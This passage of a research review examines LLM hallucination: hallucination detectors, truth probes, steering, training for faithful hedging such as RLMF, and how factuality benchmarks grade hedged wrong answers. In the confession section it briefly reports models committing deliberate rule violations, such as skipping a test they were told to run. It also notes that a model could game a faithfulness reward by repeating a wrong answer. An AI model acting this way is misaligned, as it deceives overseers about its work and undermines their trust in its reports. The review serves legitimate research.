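Labelling the question still gives some indication of what a model would do if invited to abstain. Of the questions that a model never answered correctly in round 2, about nine in ten produced at least one admission of ignorance. This suggests that one sentence in the prompt could prevent many confident errors. However, a single "I don't know" is enough for a question to get the label, and the labels do not show how many correct answers are lost to the extra caution. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything under the fourth instruction would have a confabulation rate of zero, close to the observed 4 percent.

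To tell selective abstention from blanket abstention, we would need to know how often the models abstained on questions they otherwise got right. The labels can't show this, because any question answered correctly under the original prompt counts as free of error, regardless of the responses to the other prompts. To test this directly, we could add the fourth instruction to the original prompt, grade the responses, and report correct answers, confident errors and abstentions separately.

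### What the detectors flagged

The seven detectors look for uncertainty in the wording of an answer, in the agreement between several samples, or in the model's internal activity. They produce a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The average score was highest for expressed uncertainty, at 0.61 in round 1 and 0.57 in round 2. Confabulations scored 0.54 and 0.42, and semantic illusions scored 0.43 and 0.42. Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods respond most strongly to expressed uncertainty, which is not hallucination.

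The labelling rule undermines this conclusion. The detectors had access only to the original prompt, and nearly all the questions labelled as expressed uncertainty in round 2 had received a wrong answer to that prompt with no expression of doubt. A detector that flagged such an answer was right by the paper's definition. The round 1 score of 0.61 is better evidence because the round 1 group may contain more real admissions of ignorance, but that group made up only 2 percent of errors.

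Detectors missed 34.2 percent of confabulations in round 1 and 50.4 percent of those that remained in round 2, although the answers were the same. The rate rose because the errors were grouped differently. If we pool confabulations with expressed uncertainty and weight each by its share of errors, the miss rate is about 34 percent in round 1 and 33 percent in round 2. The fourth instruction divided this pool into questions on which the model would sometimes admit ignorance, where detectors missed 31 percent of errors, and questions on which it never did, where they missed half. Other signs of doubt therefore tend to be weaker on questions where a model never admits ignorance.

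The 50.4 percent figure is imprecise. It averages seven detectors whose performance varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, and it covers only 4 percent of the errors. But if the pattern holds, it is hardest to produce a hedge for the errors that most need one.

### Why semantic illusions are easier to correct

Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged, compared with 2 to 4 percent of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the two are different kinds of error. But part of the gap follows from how they sorted the errors. The model had already answered every question in the semantic illusion group correctly at least once, and every question in the confabulation group incorrectly every time. Rephrasing the question alone would produce the right answer 13 to 17 percent of the time for the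 median semantic illusion, and almost never for a confabulation.

Kim and colleagues reply that the correction methods never had access to the paraphrases or labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing. These points rule out leakage between the labels and the methods, but not the selection effect, because the label and the correction both depend on how likely the model is to produce the right answer.

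A semantic illusion is also easy to correct only in hindsight. If 5 of 30 variants of a question produce the right title, the other 25 produce a wrong one or none, and a user without the answer key can't tell which to believe. A majority vote might well choose a wrong title. The disagreement would still be a useful warning that the answer depends on how the question is phrased. For these errors, hedging may be easier than correcting the answer.

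Correcting confabulations seems to require knowledge that the model can't access. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of them, about 20 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact. For example, retrieving a page about Adam Kalai doesn't help a model answer a question about his dissertation if the page doesn't mention it.

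The detectors' performance also varied with the source of their uncertainty estimates. Those that used the wording of answers were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, as expected if confabulations contain no hedges. Those that used the model's internal activity were the best of the uncertainty-based methods at finding confabulations. This comparison is only suggestive, because it involves just two wording-based methods and four internal ones, with one method in both groups. Other researchers have pursued the same idea by measuring internal certainty directly.

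### Errors that a model makes with high certainty

A model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, so researchers can measure how strongly it favoured an answer even if the answer has no hedge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) used such measures to look for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has given the right answer before. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more prompts and added a test of whether the model had the knowledge. Both studies used versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, with questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions benchmarks.

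In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues first asked each question six times in a plain format and treated a model as knowing the answer only if it was right all six times, a far stricter test than requiring one success among many paraphrases. They then put other text before the question, such as a polite request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate". Across models and prompts, 3 to 14 percent of previously known answers became errors.

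Between 9 and 43 percent of these errors occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the benchmark and the measure. The earlier study had found 10 to 40 percent. Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, the gap between that probability and the second-highest, and the semantic entropy of repeated samples. They set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

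"Certain" can mean less here than it usually does. In one of the earlier study's tests, the threshold was a probability of 0.5 for the first word. A model near that threshold is almost evenly divided between its answer and all the alternatives, so a faithful answer would include a hedge. Because the threshold is set from the data, some errors will also fall above it unless the measure separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The percentages therefore show how much right and wrong answers overlap on the measure, and only some of the errors involve near-complete certainty.

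The evidence is stronger in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. About 20 percent of errors had a first-word probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Simhi and colleagues also found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as certain in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how often the largest current systems make confident errors.

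These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13 to 41 percent on average, compared with 4 to 14 percent for randomly chosen errors. But they still depend on the prompt, which creates a problem for the faithful standard. If someone repeats the prompt that produced "Arctic fox" and keeps getting "Arctic fox", the model's intrinsic confidence is high and a flat statement is faithful. If they also try the plain prompt, the model switches to "polar bear", and its confidence looks much lower. Measuring intrinsic confidence over several phrasings would expose some errors that repeating a single phrasing would miss.

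The polar bear example also complicates the claim by Yona and colleagues that only more knowledge can fix confident mistakes. Llama had already answered correctly six times out of six, so teaching it the fact again might not help. It needed a more stable way of using what it had learned.

Simhi and colleagues used *steering* to test whether the model had the knowledge. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity while it answers. They calculated the adjustment from the average difference between right and wrong answers, so it supplied no facts about any particular question. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on questions the model had known, but only 5 to 7 percent of those on questions it had always got wrong. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

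A model that abstains whenever its certainty is low will miss high-certainty errors almost by definition. Simhi and colleagues found that prompts asking the model to reflect on its answer did even worse on these cases. Small classifiers that use the model's internal activity did best, and training them on extra examples of high-certainty errors improved on the general-purpose methods by 1 to 5 percent. The models' internal activity therefore contained some information about these errors, even when the output probabilities didn't reveal it.

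### Truth probes and hidden knowledge

These classifiers are called *probes*. To build one, researchers record a model's internal activity as it answers questions, mark the answers right or wrong, and train a simple program to predict the mark from the activity. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which word it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most of the useful information is at "Hartford", but earlier probes often read the end of the response.

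On TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last word to the answer itself raised the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. Testing only the last word would have badly underestimated how much the model's internal activity revealed about its errors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83. On a set of mathematics problems, the probes scored 0.92 and 0.95.

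Orgad and colleagues found, however, that a probe trained on one task worked on others only if they required similar skills, such as recalling facts. On different kinds of task, it was no better than output probabilities. Yona and colleagues cite this poor transfer as evidence that the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often missing from a model's internal activity. Orgad and colleagues conclude instead that models encode several kinds of truthfulness, not a universal one. The high scores within a task favour their reading, because a probe can't find information that isn't there. But chatbot users ask all kinds of questions, so a warning system would need many probes and a way to choose between them.

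Internal activity can also identify right answers that a model fails to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. They collected 1,000 sampled answers to each question from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters or slightly fewer. They then compared how well different scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. The measure of knowledge for each question was

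knowledge = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs).

If a model gives two right answers and three wrong ones, they form six right-wrong pairs, and a method that ranks the right answer higher in five of them scores 5/6. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe's scores ranked answers better than any score based on the models' output probabilities, by a relative margin of 40 percent on average. The margin was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies widely between models.

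For 56 percent of questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer by hand and had the probe rank it with the others. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. In Kim and colleagues' terms, repeated failures like these could look like confabulations even though the model carries information that identifies the right answer.

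These results are better evidence that models could give more right answers than that they could hedge well. Choosing the highest-ranked answer instead of the model's usual one improved accuracy by a relative 12 percent. But the knowledge measure compares candidate answers to a single question, while hedging requires comparing answers across questions. A probe might always rank a singer's true record label above the false ones and still give similar scores to its top choices for a famous singer and an obscure one. Its scores would then not show which of the two answers needed a warning.

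### Training models to confess

Developers could also train a model to report its own errors. According to Yona and colleagues, Joglekar and co-authors (2025) trained models to "confess". The models learned to confess intentional safety violations, but the ability did not transfer to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot learn to report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

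A less drastic explanation is that the model has information about its factual errors but hasn't learned to use it. A model that deliberately breaks a rule often leaves evidence in the conversation. If the instructions say to run a test and the model skips it, the model can find the omission there and report it. A wrong dissertation title leaves no such evidence, so the model would have to use whatever internal signal separates its recollections from its guesses. Training on deliberate violations might never teach it to use that signal, even if a probe could read it. The failure to transfer shows that the two kinds of confession need different information, but not that the information about factual errors is missing.

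Under the confident-error definition, a confession prevents a hallucination only if the reader receives it with the answer. If the model confesses only when asked, or in a separate report to the developer, the original answer is still a confident error.

### Is the signal absent or not yet extracted?

The experiments support two explanations for why confident errors persist. Yona and colleagues think models often lack the information needed to recognise their own errors. Their best evidence is that many methods have failed in similar ways. Errors occur with high certainty, probes don't transfer between tasks, and confession training doesn't extend to factual mistakes. The rival explanation is that the information exists but present methods use it badly. The jump in probe performance when Orgad and colleagues moved their probe to a different word supports this explanation, as do the right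 answers that Gekhman and colleagues identified after 1,000 failed samples.

A successful probe shows that a signal is present, but a failed one may just be a poor probe. Repeated failures can therefore make it more plausible that the signal is absent, but they can't prove it. A probe that worked on unfamiliar kinds of question, and found most high-certainty errors without flagging many right answers, would be strong evidence that the signal is present.

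Each reading probably fits some errors better than others. In the "Arctic fox" case, the model had the right answer, and changing the prompt brought it out. When a model guesses a birthday, it may have no information about the true date, but it could still carry a signal that the date is a guess, which is all it needs to hedge. The hardest case is a falsehood that many training documents repeat. A model would learn it in the same way as a truth, and there may be nothing inside the model that distinguishes the two. The two studies of high-certainty errors deliberately focused on questions the models could answer, so they provide little evidence about how common such learned falsehoods are.

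Even when a signal exists, most readers can't use it. A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, and an editor who receives a dissertation title sees only the wording. The signal helps her only if the developer displays it beside the answer or trains the model to put it into words.

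## Experiments that make a model's hedges match its confidence

Researchers have tried to make a model's wording reflect its internal confidence signal through prompts, fine-tuning, direct changes to its internal activity, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has produced the closest match between hedges and confidence so far. The other results are harder to interpret because a model can score fairly well on the usual measure by attaching the same hedge to every answer.

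### How researchers score a hedge

Yona and colleagues compare a model's wording with its behaviour in three steps:

1. *Intrinsic confidence.* Ask the model the same question several more times and count the samples that contradict its answer. Intrinsic confidence is 1 − (contradicting samples ÷ all samples).
2. *Expressed confidence.* Ask a second language model, the judge, how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true from its wording alone.
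3. *Faithfulness.* Find the gap between the two for each claim in the response. Faithfulness is 1 − the average gap.

Suppose a model gives "Boosting…" as the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and 4 of 10 further samples contradict it. The model's intrinsic confidence in that title is then 0.6. If it writes "It was 'Boosting…'" and the judge rates that wording at 0.95, its faithfulness is 1 − (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.65. If it writes "It was probably 'Boosting…'" and the judge rates that at 0.6, its faithfulness is 1.

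In a long response, one bluff can have little effect on the average score. If nine claims match perfectly and the tenth scores 0.65, the response still scores 0.965.

Averaging over many questions creates a similar problem. If a model's intrinsic confidence is 1.0 for 90 answers and 0.2 for 10 others, it could state all 100 with complete certainty and still have an average faithfulness score of 0.92. Researchers therefore use *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each band, and then average those results, so that a few uncertain answers count as much as many certain ones.

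According to Yona and colleagues, a cMFG of 0.5 corresponds to hedging that is independent of confidence, and current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. A score of 0.5 is right for a model that always sounds certain, but models that ignore their confidence in other ways score higher. If a model expresses the same confidence *d* in everything, the average gap between *d* and its actual confidence, across all levels from 0 to 1, is (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)/2, which is smallest when *d* is 0.5. The table below gives the results.

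| Hedging strategy | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always completely certain | 0.50 |
| Always a flat statement, rated at 0.95 | 0.55 |
| A level of confidence chosen at random each time | 0.67 |
| Always "fifty-fifty" | 0.75 |
| Always the model's intrinsic confidence | 1.00 |

The typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore come from hedges that are unrelated to the model's confidence. Researchers can rule out a blanket hedge only if the model scores above 0.75 or if they show separately that its hedges get stronger as its confidence falls.

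### Asking models to hedge

Researchers were working on matching models' wording to their internal confidence before the 2026 definitions. In 2022, Mielke and co-authors used chatbots' internal representations to reduce overconfident wording, though they measured confidence and assertiveness on a limited scale. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced the cMFG metric and found that leading models usually sounded confident even when their sampled answers disagreed.

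Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who proposed a unified definition of hallucination.) When the models were given no instruction about uncertainty, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and the exact wording made little difference.

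The researchers then tried *metacognitive prompts*. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and these prompts tell the model that it is good at judging how sure it is. The most effective version also gave examples of hedges. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the description, they tested the examples alone. The table below gives cMFG on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. A range means that prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different results.

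| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The description helped every model, but for all except Gemini, roughly two-thirds or more of the gain came from the examples alone. No score is above 0.75, the score a model would get by calling everything fifty-fifty. The prompts may have taught the models to hedge where their samples disagreed, or may only have made them sound less certain overall.

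Human raters preferred responses to the metacognitive prompts over responses to the simple request 83 percent of the time. That is a good reason for developers to use such prompts, but raters who see one response at a time can't tell how consistently the model would repeat it.

Liu, Yona and colleagues also found that a method for improving confidence estimates can make a model's hedges match its confidence less well. Fact-and-Reflection, for example, has a model set out facts and reflect on them before it states its confidence. When they added it to the simple request, GPT-4o-mini's cMFG on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21.

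### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can teach a model to hedge without a special prompt. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample a model repeatedly, estimate its confidence in one of its answers, add a hedge that matches that confidence, and train the model on the hedged answers. They want to change only how the answers are worded.

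Their scale of hedges shows how a hedge can match a model's confidence and still be false. It pairs an intrinsic confidence of 10 percent or less with the phrase "It is impossible." If a model guesses evenly among 20 plausible titles, each title has an intrinsic confidence of about 5 percent, but one of them may well be right. A reader who took the phrase literally would discard that title.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compares hedges with accuracy instead, and reports that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default. After fine-tuning, the hedges of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, outperformed both models' stated numerical confidence and a measure based on the meaning of repeated samples, at least on one set of factual questions. Ordinary words can be as informative as numbers if a developer trains the model to use them.

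Steering a model's internal activity requires no retraining. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in this activity controls how uncertain the model's wording sounds. Uncertainty measured along this direction correlated only moderately with how much the model's answers varied in meaning. A large mismatch between these two measures was a better predictor of hallucination than the variation alone. This suggests that models have a usable signal of doubt and a way to express it, but that the two are weakly connected.

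Ji and colleagues reduced confident hallucinations on short questions by about 30 percent on average by adjusting the model's wording as it answered. This is a success only under the confident-error definition, because hedging a wrong answer doesn't correct it. Like a probe, the method needs access to the model's internal activity.

### Rewarding accurate or faithful confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model reason about a question, answer it and state its confidence as a number. Their reward combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score for the stated confidence, similar to the one described earlier. They prove that this kind of reward leads to accurate, well-calibrated answers. *LLMs Should Express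 Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training with a similar reward. Both projects match a model's confidence to the chance that its answer is right.

Faithfulness is the main target in Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their method, RLMF, works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a question and gives each sentence a confidence score.
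2. The training program estimates the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from repeated samples. It rewards responses whose scores match, and also rewards correct answers, calibration and the right format.
3. The model predicts what share of its scores match. If a response is more faithful than average, the program multiplies its advantage on faithfulness by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².
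4. After training, a separate language model rewrites the scores as hedges.

If half of the scores match and the model predicts 90 percent, *Z* is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the program multiplies the advantage by 1.84. A perfect prediction would double the advantage. Since even this poor prediction gets most of the bonus, part of the method's benefit may come from giving faithfulness more weight, regardless of what the model predicts.

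The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. They used a revised measure, cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model uses. The older measure is unreliable when some confidence bands contain few answers or none.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG\* | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: cMFG\* | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
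|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, scores as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report that RLMF beat ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63 percent. The largest gap was for Qwen, which ordinary reinforcement learning made slightly worse. For Llama, the gap was about 9 percent. Qwen had learned to match its hedges to its confidence on PopQA, where it scored 0.75, but it scored only 0.20 on a test of hallucination detection. RLMF's most valuable effect may be that the skill carried over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

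Llama's starting score of 0.60 is doubtful. On all ten datasets, its score is identical to the one *MetaFaith* reported for the same model under the original cMFG, using the best simple prompt for each dataset. Two different formulas are unlikely to give the same result ten times, so the 0.60 may come from the older measure, which makes the size of Llama's improvement uncertain. The comparison between the two kinds of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on this score.

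A blanket hedge could also score well on the revised measure if a model's confidence varied little. For example, if confidence ranged only from 0.6 to 1, a model that always expressed 0.8 would score 0.9. The PopQA results broken down by confidence level are stronger evidence. With RLMF, models' expressed confidence matched their intrinsic confidence about equally well at every level, while the original models and those fine-tuned on hedged answers matched poorly at low levels, where hedges matter most.

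GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 in the same tests. Both received a metacognitive prompt but no special training, so the results show what training can add. They don't show that small models judge their own confidence better than large ones do.

A higher faithfulness score can also come with worse accuracy or calibration, which a developer who reported only faithfulness would miss. When the researchers chose training questions at random instead of by the model's own ratings, Qwen's faithfulness score rose to 0.76 but its accuracy fell from 55 to 23 percent. For Llama, RLMF produced higher faithfulness scores than ordinary reinforcement learning but left the model's intrinsic confidence further from its accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20 (lower is better).

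### Is matching words to confidence a closed-loop problem?

Yona and colleagues consider faithful uncertainty feasible because it is a "closed-loop problem", meaning that everything the model has to match is inside the model. This is clearly right in one sense, because a program could sample a model 20 times, count the contradictions and add a suitable hedge, much as Eikema, Ilia and colleagues do when they prepare training examples. But each answer would then take about 20 times as much computation. Choosing the right hedge in a single attempt is harder for the model, since it must do so without seeing the other answers it might give.

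Training a model to match its hedges to its confidence can change that confidence, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one example trains a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and other examples then teach it the title. The first example now trains the model to answer "I don't know" even though it has learned the title. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by measuring the current model's confidence as training proceeds.

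However, it introduces another risk, which is that a model could become more faithful by repeating one wrong answer instead of hedging, as in the earlier birthday example. RLMF's extra rewards for correct answers and calibration should discourage this, but a reward for faithfulness alone would not.

Later training also tends to degrade the signal by making models overconfident. A model could still match its words to the degraded signal, but its hedges would be less useful to readers. Avoiding later training isn't a solution, since *MetaFaith* found that base models hedged less faithfully than versions trained to follow instructions.

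Another concern is that a model could take the shortcut of hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. RLMF's results are evidence against the simplest shortcuts, because a model trained only on PopQA also did well on mathematics problems, where rare names are little help. The model may still have learned to recognise difficult questions in general. Researchers could test this by asking a different model to predict the first model's confidence from the question alone. If it did equally well, the hedges would not require access to the first model's internal state.

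Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models lack metacognition entirely. In their view, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a common form of words, not reading an internal signal of confidence. This reasonably describes many untrained hedges, which follow models' confidence only weakly. But the claim that models have no internal signal to read conflicts with the probes described earlier, which detected information about errors in models' internal activity.

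Part of the disagreement is about what "metacognition" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mean the human ability to notice a possible mistake, check it and withhold judgement. Faithful uncertainty requires only that a model's wording match the results of repeated sampling. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment on one task is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

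### The two ends of the loop

A more serious difficulty for the closed-loop argument is that different ways of measuring intrinsic confidence give different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. One method uses the model's internal activity, another uses the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the third uses its consistency when it repeats a step from the same starting point.

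On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the three methods gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B average confidence scores of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. A hedge that expressed 0.6 confidence would be too cautious by the first method and about right by the second. Some of the difference comes from scaling. The second method divides its raw score by 8 and caps the result at 1 to keep it between 0 and 1, and a different divisor would change the same model's faithfulness score. Developers can train a model towards one of these measures, but they can't assume that it is the model's "real" confidence.

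Expressed confidence depends on how readers interpret words, which automated judges only approximate. The judge in *MetaFaith* had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of hedges in short answers, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 scoring method in the same test. Gani and colleagues reached 0.88 with a newer judge. Readers also differ, so even a judge that perfectly matched the average reader would be wrong about some individuals.

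Models may use hedges consistently, but with different meanings than people do. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when its intrinsic confidence was 0.9, readers could learn to interpret the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it appeared, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

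The predictions worked fairly well within a dataset but less well across datasets, where GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In all 13 models, the same hedge tended to accompany higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, although in some models the tendency was weak. "I think" could therefore signal more confidence on an easy test than on a hard one, and a reader could not interpret it without knowing which kind of question she had asked.

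Most models did rank hedges in a similar order across datasets, but Liu and Cohan found that this was partly because their ranking included answers with no hedge. Without those answers, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models distinguish hedged from unhedged answers much more reliably than they distinguish one hedge from another. An editor may be able to tell from a hedge that a title needs checking, but not whether it has a 40 or an 80 percent chance of being right.

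### Whether reasoning helps

Two 2025 papers, one by Yoon and co-authors and the other by Podolak and Verma, found that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models. Yona and colleagues cite both as evidence that models have a confidence signal they can learn to use. They add that reasoning models also hallucinate more, which suggests that knowing facts and knowing one's confidence are separate abilities.

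Gani and colleagues compared versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with and without reasoning training and found that the training alone did not make the models' wording match their confidence more closely. Metacognitive prompts that had helped ordinary models also mostly failed with reasoning models.

These findings may be compatible. Gani and colleagues scored the wording of every reasoning step, and a model could hedge poorly in those steps but still estimate its confidence sensibly at the end. If so, developers should ask for confidence after the reasoning, as Damani and colleagues do, and users should be wary of taking decisive reasoning as a sign that the answer is reliable.

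One result from Gani and colleagues shows how misleading such reasoning can be. On Humanity's Last Exam, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model expressed an average confidence of 0.68 in its steps, with an average consistency of 0.65, but answered only 6 percent of the questions correctly. These figures are not directly comparable, because a wrong answer can follow from mostly sound steps. Still, both the wording and the sampling would have given a reader far too much confidence in the model's answers.

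### Deciding when to search and what to trust

Yona and colleagues argue that access to web search does not reduce a model's need to gauge its own confidence. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task, has to decide when a search is worthwhile and what to do if the results contradict its memory. Both decisions depend on that confidence.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and each search deducts 0.2 points but finds the right answer 90 percent of the time. Searching then averages 0.7 points, so an agent should search whenever its own answer has less than a 70 percent chance of being right. Always searching would waste time and money on facts the agent knows, but without any searches it would keep bluffing.

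Consistently held errors are a particular problem when an agent uses its intrinsic confidence to decide whether to search. The model described earlier repeated its answers in 95 percent of samples but was right only 60 percent of the time. If it relied on its intrinsic confidence, it would skip the search, although searching would raise its average score from 0.6 to 0.7. A search could supply the knowledge needed to correct honest mistakes, but faithful uncertainty would never trigger one, so the agent needs confidence that tracks its accuracy.

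The same is true when sources conflict. Suppose an agent remembers one title and a web page gives another, that pages of this kind are right 80 percent of the time, and that exactly one of the two is right. If the agent's memory has a 60 percent chance of being right, the page is the better bet, at about 73 percent. If its memory has a 95 percent chance, the agent should keep its own answer, which is then about 83 percent likely to be right. (This assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently. They may not, because the page could have been part of the model's training data.)

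Yona and colleagues want tests of agents to penalise poor decisions even when the final answer is right. An agent would lose marks for looking up facts it already knew, or for accepting a source that conflicted with what it knew. But if a fact has changed since the model's training, accepting the newer source is the right decision, and a test that compared the source only with the model's memory would penalise it.

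The evidence that agents lack this kind of judgement is stronger than the evidence that faithful uncertainty would supply it. Yona and colleagues cite four papers from 2025 and 2026 to support their claim that current search agents use tools too often because they judge poorly what they know. A direct test would give two agents the same tools and knowledge, train only one to track its confidence, and compare their searches and errors. It should include questions that the models consistently get wrong, because an agent guided by its own consistency would not look them up.

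## How benchmarks and developers score a hedged wrong answer

A model that learned to hedge faithfully would score almost no better on the best-known tests of factual knowledge. A *benchmark* is a set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. The rule must put every response in a category, so it implies a definition of hallucination even if nobody states one. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures". Of the five benchmarks below, three clearly count a hedged wrong answer as an ordinary error, and a fourth probably does.

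### One hedged title under five sets of rules

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single undisputed answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". A model that gives the wrong title is therefore graded incorrect whether it states the title flatly or writes "I think it was 'Boosting…', but I am not sure". The right title is likewise graded correct with or without a hedge.

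Vagueness, however, does change the grade. If a paper has 120,000 citations, the answer "100k" is graded incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced OpenAI's benchmark to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates and correcting or dropping questions with doubtful answers. Their rule for hedges is nearly the same as OpenAI's, and a hedged statement that "commits to an incorrect answer" is graded incorrect. But if a model lists several possible answers without choosing one, they grade the response "not attempted", whereas OpenAI's rule makes it incorrect. If the model settles on one answer, the grader judges that answer.

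A third benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and adds a "partially correct" grade for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 instead of 24.8. That grade has nothing to do with hedging. A response is graded as not attempted only if the model refuses, gives no answer, asks for more context or tools, or "explicitly states it does not know the answer".

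In one of the examples given to the grader, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The right answer is Ginet, and the reply is graded "not attempted". "I am not sure" is a weaker disclaimer than "I do not know", so the hedged title would most likely be graded incorrect under this rule. "I don't know, but it could have been 'Boosting…'" would probably not have been graded incorrect, although an editor would learn much the same from either sentence.

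Meta's HalluLens grades short answers in two steps. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, first have a judge decide whether the model abstained, with the instruction that a chatbot that provides an answer has not. The judge then compares the remaining answers with a reference taken from Wikipedia. The hedged title provides an answer and the answer is wrong, so it is a hallucination. (The paper also describes uncertainty as a possible ground for treating a response as a refusal, which fits poorly with that instruction.)

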